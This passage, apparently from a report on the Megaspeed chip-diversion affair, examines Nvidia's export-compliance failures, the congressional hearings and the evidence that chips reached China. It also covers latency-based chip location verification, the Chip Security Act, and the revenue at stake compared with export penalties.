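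The relationship matters for export compliance because it created a conflict of interest. Nvidia's staff had to judge whether Megaspeed was telling the truth about its chips, and they might have hesitated to hold up an order from a company whose head was close to their own chief executive, Jensen Huang, even if he never intervened. The usual remedy is for the executive to disclose the relationship and leave decisions about the customer to others, but this relationship was undisclosed. Huang said in written testimony that he had never given Megaspeed's head sensitive or confidential information. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed while she was still running it, so the conflict did not prevent the most important compliance decision, though it could have delayed that decision or limited how widely Nvidia applied it.

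### The dispute over Commerce's handling

On 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List. Sellers now need a licence to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should refuse one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in" diversion. BIS did not say that any diversion had happened. Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026) reports that Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said it would "seek all legal avenues".

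The listing came 17 months after the end-use check. During that time Nvidia's own list was the main barrier to new sales, and it did not bind Aivres or any other supplier. If BIS had put Megaspeed on the Entity List in July 2025, the GB300s that arrived in November would have needed a licence. Megaspeed knew of the investigation once agents had visited and interviewed its chief executive, so there was little reason to delay the listing to avoid alerting it, as investigators sometimes do. A better defence of Commerce is that it didn't yet have enough evidence, but the legal standard for a listing is lower than for a prosecution, and BIS eventually relied only on a risk.

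Nvidia said in November 2025 that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and was told no. If that is accurate, Commerce missed a chance to bar other vendors from selling to Megaspeed too. But the government's answer would be a weak excuse for Nvidia, which says it had already imposed its own ban by then and so must have had concerns of its own.

Critics also question how much access Nvidia had to the officials in charge. In late summer 2025, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask whether the agency had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, Bloomberg reported. Megaspeed was under investigation, Nvidia held evidence that the investigators needed, and Kessler also decided on Nvidia's licences, which made the call more sensitive than a lawyer's usual, reasonable questions about a customer's legal trouble. Two House Democrats, Sydney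 Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to provide records of Nvidia's contacts with investigators, with a deadline of 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell has separately challenged Commerce's handling of the restrictions on Megaspeed (EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales*).

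Commerce has replied publicly mainly through the joint statement, which credits the investigation to the department's "excellent work" under Lutnick. He is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, amid allegations that his department delayed investigations into chip sales. Attorney General Todd Blanche has denied that the Justice Department is investigating Lutnick.

### The hearings

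House lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. He told its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was involved. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of having lied when he said there was no evidence of diversion. He answered that he had honestly believed it.

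McGuire thinks the most important question is how many chips were diverted to China or shipped to Chinese shell companies, and says Jensen Huang "could not, or would not" answer it. Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed alone. McGuire favours tighter controls and calls the case a "massive compliance failure", but his complaint about the numbers does not depend on that view. Nvidia had been counting Megaspeed's chips for at least a year, so its chief executive should have been able to give at least an estimate.

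Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all related documents, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. He has since sought testimony from Nvidia's board. The Justice Department has also subpoenaed the company. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that prosecutors were treating Nvidia as a witness (AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026)). Bloomberg reported that the subpoenas concerned both Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Supermicro servers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*.

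### Did Megaspeed's chips reach China?

No official body has said that Megaspeed's chips reached China. Megaspeed's internal documents do not show any hardware reaching China, and some of them are consistent with a plan to run the chips in Southeast Asia. They include a seven-year lease for 96 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia and a proposed deal for another 100 megawatts. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, not counting cooling, 196 megawatts would power roughly 157,000 chips. That is comparable to the number Megaspeed reportedly bought. But much of this capacity was not due until 2026, and Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant.

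The strongest physical evidence is a GB300 rack at a data centre in Shanghai that Bloomberg linked to Alice Huang (The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026)). Bloomberg traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. A Chinese company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan, and describes its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026)). Somebody almost certainly broke US rules to get a Blackwell rack into Shanghai. It could have come through Megaspeed, but Alice Huang's connection to the building does not prove that it did.

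Loan records point to more equipment. Reuters found filings in a Chinese credit registry in which companies linked to her family and associates listed up to $270 million of AI servers and modules in China, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026). The filings do not identify any barred chips or show how the equipment entered the country. One filing lists 128 servers with 1,024 processors and a total of "989 PFLOPs", or about 966 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is close to the 16-bit speed of an H100, H800 or H200 and more than six times that of an H20. The servers therefore probably contained chips that needed a licence by 2024, when companies in this group signed leases for as many as 512 servers. But the chips may have been H800s that the companies bought lawfully before late 2023.

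The New York Times separately traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies tied to Alice Huang, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. At eight chips each, these servers would hold about 3,200 chips, just over 2 per cent of Megaspeed's reported purchases. To show that Megaspeed diverted chips, investigators would need to match serial numbers found in China with Megaspeed's deliveries. Nvidia and the server makers have the records for such a comparison, but nobody has published one.

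### Was Alibaba's remote use lawful?

Ordinary renting, even on this scale, was generally lawful until BIS restricted it on 19 November 2026. The 249 racks alone would be more than 50 times the new threshold. Alibaba's statement that Apex never diverted chips may therefore be true even if its engineers in China used thousands of them.

Megaspeed's purchases raise a legal problem because the headquarters rule already covered chips bought for a company with a Chinese parent, and Megaspeed seems to have bought servers to match Apex's requirements. Besides the 44,820-petaflop agreement, Megaspeed had a $445 million agreement with Apex for 2,248 computing modules, and it ordered exactly 2,248 servers with H200s. The deposits also roughly equalled the price of the hardware. Together, these facts make Megaspeed look more like a buyer acting for Alibaba than a cloud company with capacity to rent.

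In Alibaba's favour, the deposits were refundable, and the main agreement ran only until March 2028, after which Megaspeed would presumably have kept equipment with some years of use left. Cloud companies often order hardware to fit a large contract, and a lender might have required Megaspeed to sign one before it would lend. The documents also do not name the final users of the computing power, so it remains unproven that anyone in China used the chips remotely.

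Who owned Megaspeed could matter even more. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, sellers needed a licence for every accelerator they shipped to it from 17 November 2023 onwards. The Singaporean company that took it over in 2023 might have been a genuine owner or a front. Under the headquarters rule, BIS would have to find a Chinese parent company or show that people in China really ran the business. Showing that a Chinese citizen controlled Megaspeed would not be enough.

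### Did Nvidia know?

Selling to Megaspeed was not in itself illegal before November 2026, so the legal question is whether Nvidia knew of a fact that made a particular sale unlawful, such as a Chinese parent company or a plan to send the servers to China. Being aware that such a fact was highly probable counts as knowing it. Jensen Huang's testimony that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips therefore doesn't settle the question, and it covers only his own beliefs.

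For sales before late 2024, the case against Nvidia rests on warning signs about Megaspeed as a customer. The company had recently changed owners, had almost no money and was buying billions of dollars' worth of chips with help from Alibaba. Nvidia presumably examined Megaspeed before certifying it as a cloud partner, and any vendor that did so should have asked who was paying. Alibaba could have been a satisfactory answer, because Nvidia could lawfully supply a cloud company with a large Chinese customer. The warning signs therefore called for an inquiry but did not show that a sale was illegal.

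The evidence is stronger for 2025. By June, Nvidia had received a request for sales records, and its inspectors suspected that Megaspeed was hiding boxes. Nvidia then stopped its own sales to Megaspeed, as a vendor with unresolved doubts should under the rules. But that November it said everything was in place, which is hard to reconcile with its continuing ban. If later inspections had resolved the suspicion about the boxes, Nvidia had less reason to keep the ban, and if they had not, it should not have said that its checks had found nothing wrong.

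Nvidia's greatest legal risk comes from its partners' sales after June 2025. If it knew that Aivres was buying racks for Megaspeed and still had the same suspicions, it could be responsible for helping to supply a customer that it would no longer supply itself. If it did not know, its 50,000-chip counting error would support that defence, because the error suggests that Nvidia knew little about what its partners were selling. Prosecutors would then have to show that Nvidia had deliberately avoided finding out.

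Blanche has said that prosecutors found no evidence that Nvidia or Jensen Huang committed a crime, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026). The investigation was still active at the time, and his statement does not rule out civil penalties. The most useful evidence is probably in Nvidia's files, its inspectors' notes from Megaspeed's data centres, and whatever its partners told it about their customers in the second half of 2025.

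## Can a chip report where it is?

Nvidia sent people to data centres and warehouses to check which chips Megaspeed had. An accelerator that is switched on and online can supply some of that evidence remotely. It can reply to a message, and the time the reply takes sets a maximum distance between the chip and the sender. The chip has no satellite receiver and cannot find its own position.

### Measuring distance by delay

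The check starts from a server at a known place, run by the vendor or another trusted organisation. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it and sends the result back. The server confirms the signature and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is new, nobody can reuse an old answer, and the signature shows which chip replied. (Engineers call this proof of identity "attestation".)

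The greatest possible distance follows from the speed of the signal:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance between the server and the chip, t is the round-trip time, and v is the signal's speed, about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres of the server.

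An auditor who wants a limit that holds for every kind of link would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond. The same reply would then place the chip within 1,500 kilometres. With either figure, a server in Singapore can rule out mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

Real networks add delays that the formula leaves out. Cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the bound. If such delays take up 6 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, but the server cannot detect this and has to allow for 1,000. Repeating the test helps because congestion varies and the fastest reply gives the tightest limit. A slow reply leaves open whether the chip is nearby or has moved.

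Several servers can narrow the area where a chip could be. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are about 310 kilometres apart. If a chip answers a server in each city within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometres of both. The circles around the two cities overlap in an area about 90 kilometres wide and 250 kilometres long. One server would leave a circle 400 kilometres across.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond would use up that margin. At this accuracy the method could not reliably tell a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor, but it could easily tell either from one in Shanghai. Northern Vietnam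 is harder because Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server there could rule out China only if the chip answered within 1.4 milliseconds.

### Cost, trials and blind spots

Chip designers would have to do most of the work. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, say that Nvidia or AMD would have to give each chip a unique key, update its firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) and set up servers near the main data centre hubs. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

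*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up and maintain a system of several dozen servers for several years. Both papers rely on the same earlier study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, so the lower figure is not independent evidence that the system would be cheap. The difference hardly matters for a large vendor, since even $12.5 million is less than the price of four of the GB300 racks that Megaspeed's subsidiary ordered. Staff to follow up on chips that fail to respond could well cost more than the servers.

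Estimates of how soon vendors could do this have shortened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tracking by signal delay as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think it could take about one. They report that a rudimentary version already exists for Nvidia's H100. They also rate the method's effectiveness as "high", but this is their own judgement rather than a field result. A prototype can show that an H100 answers correctly, but not how often a system covering hundreds of thousands of chips would raise false alarms or miss a diversion.

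The check works only once a chip is installed and online, so it can't locate servers in a lorry or a warehouse. Supermicro did not audit its buyer until August 2025, about three months after a large batch of servers had allegedly left for China. If the buyer had been required to bring each server online within 60 days, the missing reports would have been noticeable by mid-July. But a new data centre may still be waiting for electricity, and some banks and government agencies keep their machines off the internet for security. A vendor would have to decide in advance how long a chip may go without reporting before somebody visits.

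Avellar and Grunewald accept that a capable adversary could evade the location check. They recommend a central register of where each chip belongs, and closely spaced servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. They would measure signal delay continuously as a first test and send auditors when the results look wrong.

Nor can signal delay reveal remote users. Chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents unlawfully will correctly show that they are in Malaysia.

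### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia first advertised its Fleet Intelligence software for maintenance but now presents it as an answer to smuggling. In December 2025, the company announced the "opt-in, customer-installed" service for monitoring large numbers of accelerators, and it made the service generally available for free in May 2026.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send readings to a service in Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the readings cover power use, temperature, workload, memory errors, the condition of the links between chips, and the versions of the installed software. The agent only reads data and cannot change a machine's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects.

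The service can also verify a chip's identity and firmware, a check called attestation. The chip signs measurements of its configuration, and another Nvidia service compares them with the expected values, daily or on demand. Nvidia offers attestation only for Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the H100 and H200 and, according to its release notes, the A100 from version 1.4. But the inventory of these older chips depends on what the server's ordinary software reports. The release notes also say that version 1.3 fixed a fault that had given several GB200 chips the same serial number. Duplicate serial numbers are a minor problem for maintenance, but a serious one when an auditor has to match the inventory against export documents.

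#### Where the location comes from

According to Nvidia's technical documents, the dashboard groups machines by location into "compute zones", each covering a data centre, state or country. These zones have little to do with signal delay. In an early version of the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the operator assigned machines to zones by hand. In version 1.4.1, the agent assigns them, but the operator can supply the zone's name when enrolling a machine. If the operator names a zone "Johor", that name is the operator's own statement about where the server is, much like the address on an end-user statement.

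News reports describe a stronger check. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system uses communication delay to assess whether chips are where they should be. Avellar and Grunewald also write that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a check based on delays to its own servers, starting with Blackwell. Nvidia told Wccftech that its location technology indicates the country in which a chip is operating. The release notes up to version 1.6 list no such feature. Nvidia may run the check on its own side of the service, where customers would not see it, or may not yet offer it to everyone. The difference is important to BIS because an operator can type in a false location, so only a measured location is evidence of where the chip is.

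#### Who has to use it, and who sees the results

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning newer companies abroad that mainly rent out accelerators, but it gave no starting date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. That condition gives Nvidia some leverage over firms that buy its chips from server makers. The Fleet Intelligence requirement does not cover a reseller in California, or a factory in Thailand that buys servers for its own use.

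The readings go to Nvidia's cloud, where customers can see their own machines. The service keeps data for 365 days by default. In the arrangement Nvidia describes, customers use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits, but BIS can't see the data directly. Since version 1.5, customers can request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which lets an auditor confirm that the report is unaltered. The report may still be incomplete. If it lists 900 chips, an auditor can tell only from sales records whether the operator should have 1,000.

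Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 accelerators, which may be fewer than Megaspeed alone acquired.

#### Has it caught anyone?

Nvidia has published no case in which Fleet Intelligence detected a diversion. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" it to help detect and prevent smuggling, but gave no example. The lack of examples does not prove the tool useless, since it became generally available only in May and companies rarely publicise investigations. While the software was optional, it was unlikely to catch many smugglers, because a company planning to resell its servers in China had good reason not to install it.

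If reporting were mandatory, Nvidia would know which customers should be reporting and could investigate those whose machines never appeared. The system's usefulness would then depend less on the software than on what Nvidia did when a large customer stopped reporting. An unexplained gap could also count as a red flag for the customer's next order.

### Other ways to keep track of hardware

Signal delay is one of several methods, and they ask for different things from the vendor:

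| Method | What the vendor must supply | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Keys, firmware and a network of servers | The chip is within a certain distance of a server |
| Serial-number audit | A list of the chips sold to each customer | The chips were in the building on the day of the visit |
| Random return request | The same list, and ideally spare chips | The requested chip was close enough to arrive on time |
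| Tamper-evident hardware | A redesigned chip package or server case | Nobody has opened the equipment since the vendor sealed it |
| Expiring licence | A chip that stops working without a valid permit, and a service that renews permits | The operator still has permission to use the chip |

A serial-number audit needs no new technology, but it needs a reliable list. BIS's records of what applicants and exporters have declared show what was shipped over the years, not what a particular building should contain today. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case showed that inspectors also have to test machines and examine labels.

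Random return requests would let inspectors check chips without travelling. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick a chip by serial number and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An operator whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to get one back in time. A small number of requests could reveal a large diversion. If a tenth of an operator's chips were missing, 30 random requests would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰).

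The burden looks tolerable for older equipment. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. Newer systems would be harder to handle because a GB300 board carries both accelerators and an ordinary processor, and the operator would have to remove all of them. BIS has no register of who owns each chip and would need one, along with secure storage and trained staff at the embassies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

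International nuclear inspectors have long put surveillance cameras in tamper-evident containers, which show whether anyone has interfered with them. A similar seal on a server would make it harder to swap or alter the chips inside, but it does not report the server's location, and someone still has to inspect it in person.

Some researchers would go further and add a separate secure processor between the accelerator and the outside world. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that such a processor is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location checks to an existing secure processor would take less than a year. It adds that if the processor were strong enough to enforce rules by itself, the chip's location would matter much less.

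An expiring licence is the only method in the table that would stop a stolen chip from working. The chip would need a new permit every few months, signed by the vendor or a regulator, and would slow down or shut off without one. It would also need a trustworthy clock or usage counter, and a way to block older firmware that lacked the restriction. Legitimate users, such as hospitals, would depend on the vendor's renewal service and on any government able to tell the vendor whose licences to renew.

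### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it has supporters in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

The committee's text of the bill is much looser than the tracking law that politicians and journalists usually describe. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provision. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", as far as is practicable and with techniques feasible when the law takes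 effect.

The definition of a mechanism includes software, firmware, hardware and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The Commerce Department could therefore carry out the law without having any chip report its location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies and location signals as alternatives.

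Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an operator might have time to prepare. The criticism is fair, although nothing in the quoted passage stops the department from ordering surprise visits. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long and says the original bill had shorter ones. If the President signed the bill in December 2026, the department would have until December 2027. The requirement covers transfers inside a foreign country, so it could apply to older servers when their owners sell them, but it apparently would not cover chips that stay with the same owner for the same use.

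#### Who supports it?

The bill's sponsors say the technology exists. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia may have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the technical measures with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that he said they never put it in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

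Foster has an interest in that account of the conversation, but Nvidia's own product supports it. Nvidia tells journalists that its software can identify the country where a chip is running, so it can hardly maintain that doing so is infeasible. The association's doubts are more persuasive if the law demands precise, continuous tracking of every accelerator from every vendor, including designers with far less money than Nvidia, but they are weak if the department can satisfy the law with audits.

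Some supporters have money at stake too. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology, told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). The three companies acknowledged that they would benefit.

Nvidia's public tone has changed since the Megaspeed affair. On 30 November, it said it looked forward to working with Congress against smuggling, but it did not endorse the Chip Security Act by name. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval negotiators needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, according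 to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren supports all three and wants exported chips "tagged" so officials can tell which country they go to.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and McGuire expects the export measures to become law by the end of the year. They had not become law as of 5 December, and the negotiators could still change the wording.

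### Is a location check a back door?

When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over the H20, a chip then on sale, it alleged that the chip might contain a back door, a hidden way around a device's normal security. The regulator cited claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips was mature. It also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, although Congress had not passed the bill that would require them.

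Nvidia denied the accusation, saying in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A kill switch disables a device remotely. Nvidia argued that hackers would eventually find any such feature, and that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". When it announced its monitoring software that December, it repeated to CNBC that "There is no kill switch", in a story reposted by Vietnam Star.

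Supporters of location checks can accept nearly all of Nvidia's argument against kill switches, because the bill requires location verification but not a kill switch. In a delay check, a server sends the chip a number to sign and measures how long the reply takes. This gives the server no control over the chip and no access to the customer's data. The function also would not be secret if the law required it and the vendor documented it. Nvidia's objection does apply to an expiring licence, which works by disabling the chip, but it does not show that a delay check is dangerous.

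Location checks do carry some risk. Any added code that handles outside messages can contain mistakes, and a database of where the world's accelerators are would be valuable to spies. A foreign customer can read the source code of Fleet Intelligence's agent but not all of the chip's firmware. However, the customer already depends on Nvidia for firmware updates, so if it believes Washington could force Nvidia to send it a malicious one, it has reason to worry even without location checks.

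The commercial objection is that buyers will prefer chips that nobody tracks. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 after the summons, but they also wanted companies to buy Chinese processors, so the episode does not show how many sales Nvidia lost to fear of tracking. The prices that Chinese buyers later paid for servers with H200s suggest that many did not greatly fear back doors. AMD could now win a customer from Nvidia by asking less of that customer. A legal requirement would treat American vendors alike, but it would not bind Huawei.

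Honest buyers outside China may care more about delivery dates than about tracking. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, said the new export rules had put customers who had already passed proper checks through "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that if promising to install the software helped his company get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". Nvidia's announcement does not say that BIS will approve customers faster if they agree to install it.

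## How much revenue is at stake, and do penalties outweigh it?

A vendor that refuses a doubtful order loses the revenue immediately, while a penalty for accepting it may come years later or not at all. Lawful sales to China now make up a small part of Nvidia's revenue, but the profit on a single forbidden sale can still exceed the expected penalty, particularly for a chip designer, whose margins are far higher than a server maker's.

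### What China has been worth to Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia's annual reports give the following sales to customers with billing addresses in China, including Hong Kong. The figures cover gaming cards and other products as well as accelerators.

| Financial year ending in January | Sales billed to China | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
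| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

The controls began during the 2023 financial year. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell by half between 2022 and 2025, but sales there more than doubled in dollars because the company's total revenue grew so fast.

The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 was a much bigger shock. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. By the quarter that ended in October 2025, its data centre chip sales to China were "essentially nil", according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

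AMD took an $800 million charge on its MI308 in the second quarter of 2025, which turned an operating profit of about $670 million into a loss of $134 million. The company had warned that export restrictions would cost it $1.5 billion in revenue that year, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In the fourth quarter, AMD resumed sales to China, sold about $390 million of MI308s there, and reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge. That left a net charge of about $440 million for the year.

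China has mattered even less to Nvidia's recent results. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of the total. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming none from data centre processors in China, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

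AMD forecast about $100 million of MI308 sales to China for the first quarter of 2026. Its total data centre revenue reached $8.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Even if AMD had repeated its $390 million of Chinese sales, they would have been less than 5 per cent of that total.

The licences BIS has approved are worth far more than these sales. AMD had approval for at least 300,000 chips by May 2026. At an assumed $15,000 each, they would bring in $4.5 billion, more than half of AMD's latest quarterly data centre revenue. Nvidia's approvals, for at most 580,000 chips, would bring in about $17 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, or 16 per cent of its quarterly data centre revenue. Relative to its revenue, AMD therefore stands to gain more than Nvidia from licensed trade with China, and would lose more if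 BIS stopped trusting it.

### Why billing addresses say little about where chips go

In the year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of revenue to Singapore and $20.6 billion to Taiwan. The Singapore figure is based on where customers were billed, and many international companies pay for their equipment through a Singaporean office while the goods go elsewhere, so it is weaker evidence of large-scale smuggling than some commentators took it to be. Much of the Taiwanese figure comes from manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, which buy chips, build them into servers and ship many of the servers to the United States.

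The same method can hide Chinese demand. Aivres, the server maker that seems to have supplied Megaspeed's racks in 2025, is based in California. Nvidia would therefore count chips sold to Aivres as American revenue, even if they went to Malaysia and the final customer was Alibaba.

Smuggling estimates give a better idea of the revenue involved. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $14 billion, or around 4 per cent of Nvidia's revenue over roughly the same two years. Nvidia would not have lost all of that revenue under perfect enforcement, because other customers were waiting for many of the same chips.

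### What the law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the main penalties. Wilfully breaking the rules is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without proving wilfulness. The maximum for each violation is about $374,000 (the 2025 figure, which rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

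The maximum civil penalty for a $30 million order is $60 million, which is twice the order's value and sixty times the criminal fine in the Act. Prosecutors can seek a larger criminal fine under a general federal law that allows fines of twice the gain from a crime. A convicted company may also have to forfeit the proceeds.

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which stops it from exporting American goods and stops others from supplying it with them. BIS did this in April 2018 to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. After President Trump intervened, BIS lifted the order in return for a $1 billion penalty and another $400 million held in escrow. A full denial order would ruin Nvidia or AMD too, since the chips TSMC makes for them are subject to the EAR. But it would also cut off American cloud companies and the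 government's own suppliers from their chips, so neither vendor has much reason to fear one.

Individuals are easier to punish than companies. BIS can fine an employee or bar them from the export trade, and a conviction can lead to a ban of up to ten years.

### What companies have paid

The largest recent settlements involve companies that sell other products to the technology industry:

| Company and year | What it sold | Value of the sales | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales |
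|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives for Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.3 |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip design tools for a Chinese military university | about $45 million | about $140 million | 3.1 |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking machines for SMIC, China's largest foundry | about $126 million | about $252 million | 2.0 |

Applied Materials sent partly finished machines to its South Korean subsidiary, which completed them and shipped them to SMIC without the necessary licence. BIS imposed the full civil maximum. Cadence paid a higher multiple of its sales because it also pleaded guilty to a crime, so its total includes a criminal fine and forfeited proceeds. BIS said Seagate's penalty was more than twice the company's estimated profit on its sales, though it was small relative to the sales themselves, and let the company pay over five years.

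These sums are larger than BIS's yearly enforcement budget but small for the biggest vendors. Nvidia currently earns $252 million in operating profit about every seven hours. A change in the rules has so far cost Nvidia far more than a violation has cost any of these three companies. Its charge for the H20, a product it had sold lawfully, was 15 times Seagate's penalty.

Commerce and the Department of Justice said in their joint statement on Megaspeed that monetary penalties in export control cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but they did not explain the calculation. Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million under President Biden, so an eighteen-fold rise in the total would mean more than $5 billion. The Cadence and Applied Materials settlements together come to less than a tenth of that.

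Supermicro's history shows that a small penalty may achieve little. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* that the company pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and paid three agencies about $455,000 in total. The sentencing memo called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes". It would be unfair to blame those fines for the alleged smuggling to China by some of the company's staff nearly two decades later, but they were probably too small to worry a company that was soon selling billions of dollars' worth of servers.

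### When does a forbidden sale pay?

Suppose that a forbidden sale earns the vendor a profit of G, and that the government catches and punishes the vendor with probability p. If the penalty is F, a vendor that cares only about money gains from the sale when:

G > p × F

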